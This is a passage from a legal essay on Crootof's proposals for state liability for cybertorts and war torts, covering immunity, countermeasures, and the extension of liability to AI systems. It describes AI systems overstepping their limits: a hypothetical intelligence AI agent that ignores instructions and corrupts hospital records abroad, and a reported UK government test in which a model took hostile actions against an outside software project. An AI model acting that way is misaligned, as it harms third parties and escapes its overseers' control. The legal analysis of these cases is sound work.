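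States with reputations and trade to protect are more likely to pay. Walton points out that a government can pay for harm caused by a lawful act without admitting wrongdoing, which makes settlement easier. States may also become more willing to pay over time. France eventually agreed to arbitrate over the damage after its intelligence agents blew up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*.

A state that can easily afford compensation presents the opposite problem, because it may treat the payment as a fee for hacking. Crootof acknowledges in a footnote that liability may encourage "efficient breaches", in which a state breaks a rule because the benefit exceeds the cost. The danger is greatest with espionage, where stolen secrets may be worth far more than the victim's repair bill. Punitive damages would increase what the state owes, if states ever gave a tribunal the power to award them. Payment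 would also not excuse conduct that another rule forbids, such as altering votes. Where no other rule forbids the conduct, letting states act and pay for the harm is close to what Crootof wants, since she presents room for states to experiment as one of the proposal's benefits.

### How countermeasures come back

The main advantage Crootof claims for state liability is that a claim for money is less likely to escalate a conflict than countermeasures are. But she also writes that failure to pay might itself be an internationally wrongful act, which would allow countermeasures. She puts this tentatively, but it is hard to avoid, because if international law obliges a state to pay, refusing to pay is a breach.

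Walton builds this into her scheme and defends it as a way to slow things down. The victim state must first claim compensation and allow a significant period for negotiation or legal proceedings. It may turn to countermeasures only if these fail. She adds that existing law already requires a victim state to call for reparation first, so her scheme only strengthens that step.

The reply works for attacks that are already unlawful, because without liability the victim would have a right to countermeasures sooner. It works much less well for lawful but harmful operations, which are the proposal's main concern. Their victims currently have no right to countermeasures, and liability would give them one whenever the other state refused to pay. Refusal is also plainly the government's own act, so a victim that could not attribute the original hack might still gain the right to countermeasures by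 showing causation, which is easier. North Korea would predictably refuse to pay for WannaCry, which could give dozens of states that right at once. The proposal's overall effect on escalation therefore depends on how often states would settle, and neither author offers evidence on that.

### Can victims sue for themselves?

Companies and hospitals might prefer to bring their own claims, but state immunity generally prevents one country's courts from hearing claims against another state. Walton was hopeful about an exception for torts committed in the country where the victim sues. An American court relied on this exception to deny Chile immunity over a car bomb that Chilean officials had set off in Washington in 1976. But the exception may not cover most hacking, because hackers usually work from abroad.

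Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* (2026), by the law student Vaishali Patro, shows that countries treat that problem differently. American courts require the whole tort to take place in the United States, so in 2017 a claim that Ethiopia's government had spied from abroad on someone in the United States failed. British courts require only some harmful act in Britain, and in 2023 they refused immunity to Saudi Arabia and Bahrain in spyware cases. Canada, Argentina and Israel require only that the damage occur on their territory, but no court in those countries had yet applied the rule to a cyber tort. Even a favourable immunity rule would not help much against a state whose networks the attackers only passed through, because the victim would have to prove that the state's government knew of the attack.

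Immunity is a smaller obstacle to Crootof's proposal than to private lawsuits, since a government can claim compensation for its citizens' losses directly from the other state. But it still needs a forum to hear the claim. In June 2026, Völkerrechtsblog noted that no such case had come before the ICJ and described a remaining gap in jurisdiction over cyber torts. It proposed filling the gap with a procedure like the one in the UN Cybercrime Convention, under which states first negotiate, then go to arbitration, and may turn to the ICJ if they cannot agree on how to arbitrate. Governments may have sought compensation privately, since diplomatic claims need not leave a public record, but claims kept private do little to deter other states.

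## From cyberoperations to autonomous weapons and AI

Two years before the cybertorts article, Crootof (2016) had already proposed, in *War Torts*, that states pay for harm that nobody intended. She asked who should be held responsible when a weapon that chooses its own targets attacks the wrong one. Her example was a naval system that patrols a set area and torpedoes whatever it identifies as an enemy warship. If it sank a cruise ship, many people would call that a war crime, but it might not be one, because a war crime requires someone to have acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly.

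### War torts before and after cybertorts

States could close that gap by making carelessness a war crime. Crootof rejects this because the law of armed conflict already tolerates some unintended civilian deaths, and mistakes are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a criminal. She also doubts that states could confine the new crime to autonomous weapons, because it would be hard to justify punishing carelessness with one weapon but not with another that did the same damage.

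Her alternative was the "war tort", which in 2016 meant a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is responsible. A weapon's actions would count as those of the state that fielded it, making the state strictly liable for them. Crootof thought it would be nearly impossible to prove who had been careless in designing, building or using such a complex system. A negligence rule would also let a state avoid paying by taking proper care, however often it used the weapons. Strict liability would give it a reason to use them less. The state could still defend itself against a claim by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

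Crootof suggested that states might accept this because they object more to being blamed than to paying. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its Aegis combat system mislabelled the plane as a fighter jet. The United States offered the families compensation soon afterwards and agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. The case supports her point about blame, but it is a poor example of a machine acting alone, since the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. She also cited the roughly $32 million that the United States paid to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Those payments were voluntary, so they do not show that states would accept a duty to pay.

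The 2016 rule also had a weakness in that it required a serious violation of the law, though not fault, and an accident may not be such a violation. Many military lawyers hold that an attack on the wrong target is lawful if the attacker made an honest and reasonable mistake. On that view, a state that had tested its weapon thoroughly might owe nothing for the cruise ship. Crootof knew of broader proposals and cited Michael Reisman, who argued in 1997 that states should compensate civilians for unintended injuries whether or not anyone had broken the law of war.

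In 2018 Crootof extended liability to lawful acts, though only for cyberoperations. In a footnote, she suggested that states might also be strictly liable for accidents in war generally. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) then applied the broader principle to armed conflict. The paper has the same main title as her 2016 paper, but it would make states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war, whatever weapon caused it. A family could claim for a home destroyed in a lawful airstrike even if a human pilot had chosen the target.

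Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, sets out the choices needed to make this work. Claims could go to an international tribunal, a claims commission, a victims' fund, domestic courts or some combination. States would also have to settle who may claim and against whom, how much harm qualifies, whether liability depends on fault, how close the causal link must be, and what defences and remedies are available. Crootof's overall aim is to make victims more likely to receive compensation. She considers one-off bodies, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, too limited because they help only particular groups of victims.

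The cybertorts article is largely about giving governments a peaceful way to respond to each other, while the later articles are about getting money to civilians. The abstracts of the 2022 and 2023 articles do not mention cybertorts, but the proposals share the principle that a state should pay for serious harm even when it acted lawfully.

States could also apply that principle outside tort law. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes adapting an American scheme from the Second World War era that compensates civilian contractors for death and injury from war risks. States would offer similar compensation to any civilian harmed by their military operations. They could pay without deciding whether an attack was lawful or whether a person or a machine had made the mistake.

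### Parallel proposals for AI

Writing on AI that cites the cybertorts article is hard to find. Recent work on AI and international liability deals with some of the same problems but mostly reaches its conclusions through different arguments. This work shows that other lawyers see a gap in the law, but it doesn't show that they have adopted Crootof's proposal for filling it.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) is the closest in subject. It examines compensation for AI harms that cross borders, and its main models are schemes for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and financial crises. Tran cites a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that Crootof co-wrote, but not the cybertorts article.

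Under the nuclear treaties, the operator of a reactor is liable without proof of fault, and victims can bring claims only against the operator. The Paris Convention provides compensation in layers, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. Governments therefore pay after the private operator's insurance, whereas under Crootof's proposal the state that caused the harm pays first.

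Tran gives a reason to be wary of using public money for AI. Private companies do most of the development and keep the profits, so a government guarantee would leave the public with the losses. The case for state funding is stronger where a government is closely involved, such as by deploying the system itself. Crootof's rule also fits those situations best.

Copying the nuclear rule would also make it hard to decide whom to hold liable. A reactor has one operator, usually a large one, but the company that deploys an AI system may be a start-up that uses someone else's model and may be unable to pay for a serious accident. Tran expects the solution to combine strict liability, pooled funds and international risk-sharing.

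*State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* notes that most of the debate on military AI has concerned autonomous weapons, with little attention to other military uses. It deals with state responsibility for wrongful uses of AI, including how to attribute them to a state, and not with liability for lawful harm. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* considers how the rules on individual guilt might adapt. In one of its scenarios, a state official deliberately manipulates a system's training data, so Crootof's 2016 premise that nobody acted wilfully does not apply.

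### Can a state use force by accident?

Under Crootof's proposal, victims would not have to prove intent, but existing law may not always require this either. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks whether a state breaks the UN Charter's ban on force when its AI system causes damage that nobody intended. Most scholars who discuss the question require intent, and many require hostile intent towards the state that suffers the damage. On that view, a state does not breach the ban if its spying software accidentally wipes a foreign government's data, or if a missile it aims at one country hits another.

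Buchan argues that a state can violate the ban on force without intent or negligence, as long as it causes effects serious enough to count as force. One piece of evidence is the reaction to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by an American aircraft whose crew had outdated maps. China called the attack a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. But none of them specifically invoked the ban on force, and other scholars take China's failure to do so as a sign that intent matters.

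Recent government statements on cyberoperations give Buchan better support. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of intent. The statements less clearly exclude negligence, since deciding whether someone was careless depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. Buchan replies that negligence also depends on whether the state took reasonable precautions, which is not part of the reasonable expectation test. He treats foreseeability as part of causation, so that a state is not responsible for every remote consequence of its actions.

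Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, takes a similar view and applies it to AI systems too opaque for anyone to reconstruct why they acted. Stuxnet spread beyond the industrial systems it was reportedly designed to attack, and Marques argues that a state releasing such software should foresee that risk. He argues that states should also foresee the exploitation of known weaknesses in AI, such as an enemy corrupting the data from which a system learns. In his view, only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented form of manipulation might break the causal chain.

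Marques's standard is less strict than it first appears. He would hold a state responsible if it deployed AI "without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision", which sounds much like a negligence standard. A state that had tested its system carefully might escape responsibility under his approach but still have to pay under strict liability.

If Buchan is right, existing law already covers some of the worst AI accidents, so their victims have less need of a new rule. But he would exclude purely economic damage from the ban on force, along with physical or digital damage that is not serious enough. Crootof's proposal would matter most for these excluded harms.

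### An AI cyberoperation that goes astray

Crootof's 2018 article does not discuss this case or the next two, so the analysis extrapolates from her rule rather than reporting her views.

Suppose an intelligence agency sends an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of actions on its own, to copy files from a foreign ministry. While looking for a way in, the agent enters a hospital network in a third country and corrupts the patient records. The hospital has to cancel operations and rebuild its systems.

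The cybertort model fits this case well. The agency is part of the state, so its operation counts as the state's own even if the agent ignored its instructions. The hospital's government would have to show significant harm and a causal link to the operation, but not that anyone wanted to damage the records or why the agent took that route. A claim under existing law would be less certain. An accident is not coercive, so it is probably not unlawful intervention, and states disagree about both sovereignty and accidental force.

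The standard of liability is harder to settle. Crootof supported strict liability for ultrahazardous activities but left open whether it should apply to other unintended harm. Deploying an agent that its own designers cannot predict seems ultrahazardous. But if causation depends on foreseeability, that unpredictability could also help the defendant state, which could argue that nobody expected the agent to enter a hospital.

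A tribunal could avoid this result by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Anyone who releases an autonomous hacking tool on the internet should expect that it may enter the wrong network. This test is close to Marques's reasoning about Stuxnet. Without it, states could most easily avoid liability for the least predictable systems. The test would not help a government that could not discover which state had released the tool.

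### A government test that reaches outside systems

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an AI model took hostile actions against a real outside software project. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted. The incident was therefore not a cybertort, which requires significant harm in another country.

Suppose a future British government test did more damage and disabled a payment company in another country for several days. Britain holds that there is no separate rule of sovereignty that cyber activity can breach, and a testing accident would not coerce the other state. Under Britain's reading of the law, the test might well break no rule unless the damage amounted to a use of force. State liability would give the other country a claim without requiring Britain to change its legal position or admit wrongdoing.

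Strict liability is harder to defend for safety tests of AI models than for weapons or spying. In 2016 Crootof argued that one advantage of strict liability was that states would use dangerous weapons less often. But safety tests can protect people in many countries, and making governments pay for every accident might lead them to run fewer tests. A negligence standard would discourage testing less. The claimant would ask whether the testers should have disconnected the model from the internet, limited what it could do or stopped it sooner.

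To prove negligence, a victim would need evidence that the testing body holds, including logs of what the model did and records of the safeguards. A compromise would be to presume negligence whenever a test goes beyond its intended limits, and let the government rebut this by proving that it took reasonable care. The victim would not be disadvantaged by lacking access to the records, and a careful tester would still have a defence.

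### A private agent that harms people abroad

Crootof's model is harder to apply to most AI companies because they are not state organs. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages payments, and a fault causes the agent to empty the accounts of small businesses in ten other countries. The losses could meet Crootof's definition of an international cybertort, but that alone would not make the company's home state liable.

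If states owe only a duty not to cause harm themselves, the home state would probably owe nothing. A duty to prevent harm might make it liable for failing to regulate the company, though states disagree about how far due diligence applies online. Crootof's broadest approach to causation, if it covered every licensed or regulated company, could make the United States liable for harm caused by much of the world's AI industry. The Space Liability Convention makes states liable for private launches from their territory, but launches are few and easy to trace, while companies and individuals run enormous numbers of AI agents.

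*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a different basis for state responsibility. It argues that states must address threats to life arising from AI developed on their territory, including threats to people abroad. It relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' finding that states can be responsible for significant environmental damage that harms people outside their borders, and extends that finding to AI by analogy. Even if the argument succeeds, it would help people whose lives were in danger, not businesses that lost money, and only if the state had failed in its duty.

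Several states may also contribute to the same accident. A company in one country might train the model, a company in another might adapt it, and a third company might deploy it through data centres somewhere else. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company that deployed it is the clearer defendant, while the liability of the model's developer remains unsettled. Suing their governments instead would still require deciding who contributed what.

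A leaked AI model would raise a problem like that of the NSA tool used in WannaCry. A government that lost control of its own dangerous model might be liable for storing it carelessly. If a private developer instead published a model deliberately, the developer's home state would have neither stored nor released it, so a claim against that state would again depend on a duty to regulate.

### Suing the company instead

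The company is the obvious defendant for the small businesses whose accounts the agent emptied. Domestic tort law lets them sue it directly, without persuading their own government to act. A private company normally has no state immunity. A court with jurisdiction can order it to produce internal records and can seize its assets if it refuses to pay. Crootof's proposal offers neither power unless states create a tribunal and grant it that authority.

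Tort law already applies to at least some harms caused by advanced AI in the United States. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the default way the country currently governs the development of the most advanced systems. But most tort law is made by individual American states and varies between them. Courts will settle many questions only as cases arise, unless legislatures act first. A foreign victim may also have to establish which country's courts can hear the claim and which law applies.

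These obstacles can stop even a simple claim. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not proceed, even though it involved one identifiable victim and one company. Someone in a poorer country, with less money for lawyers and weaker courts, would probably find it harder to sue. A government could help by funding a group claim or negotiating with the company's home state, and it could do either without treating the AI accident as a tort by the home state.

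Tort law also has to deal with harm that no person chose. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a "responsibility gap" that arises because an AI system may act in ways its developers and users did not intend but cannot itself be liable. Courts can narrow the gap by dividing liability among several defendants, or by making one party answer for another, as employers answer for employees. This is hardest when the harm cannot be traced to particular defendants.

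Diffuse harm is difficult for both systems to handle. Suppose many AI services, made in several countries, gradually make public information less reliable. No single company or state may have caused enough of the damage to be liable, and the damage would be hard to price. Suing more defendants would not solve this, because the claimant would still have to separate each service's effect from the others'. Tran suggests that collective compensation funds may help where harm is diffuse or hard to attribute. Companies could pay into such a fund according to their size or the risks they create, though someone would still have to decide which losses qualify.
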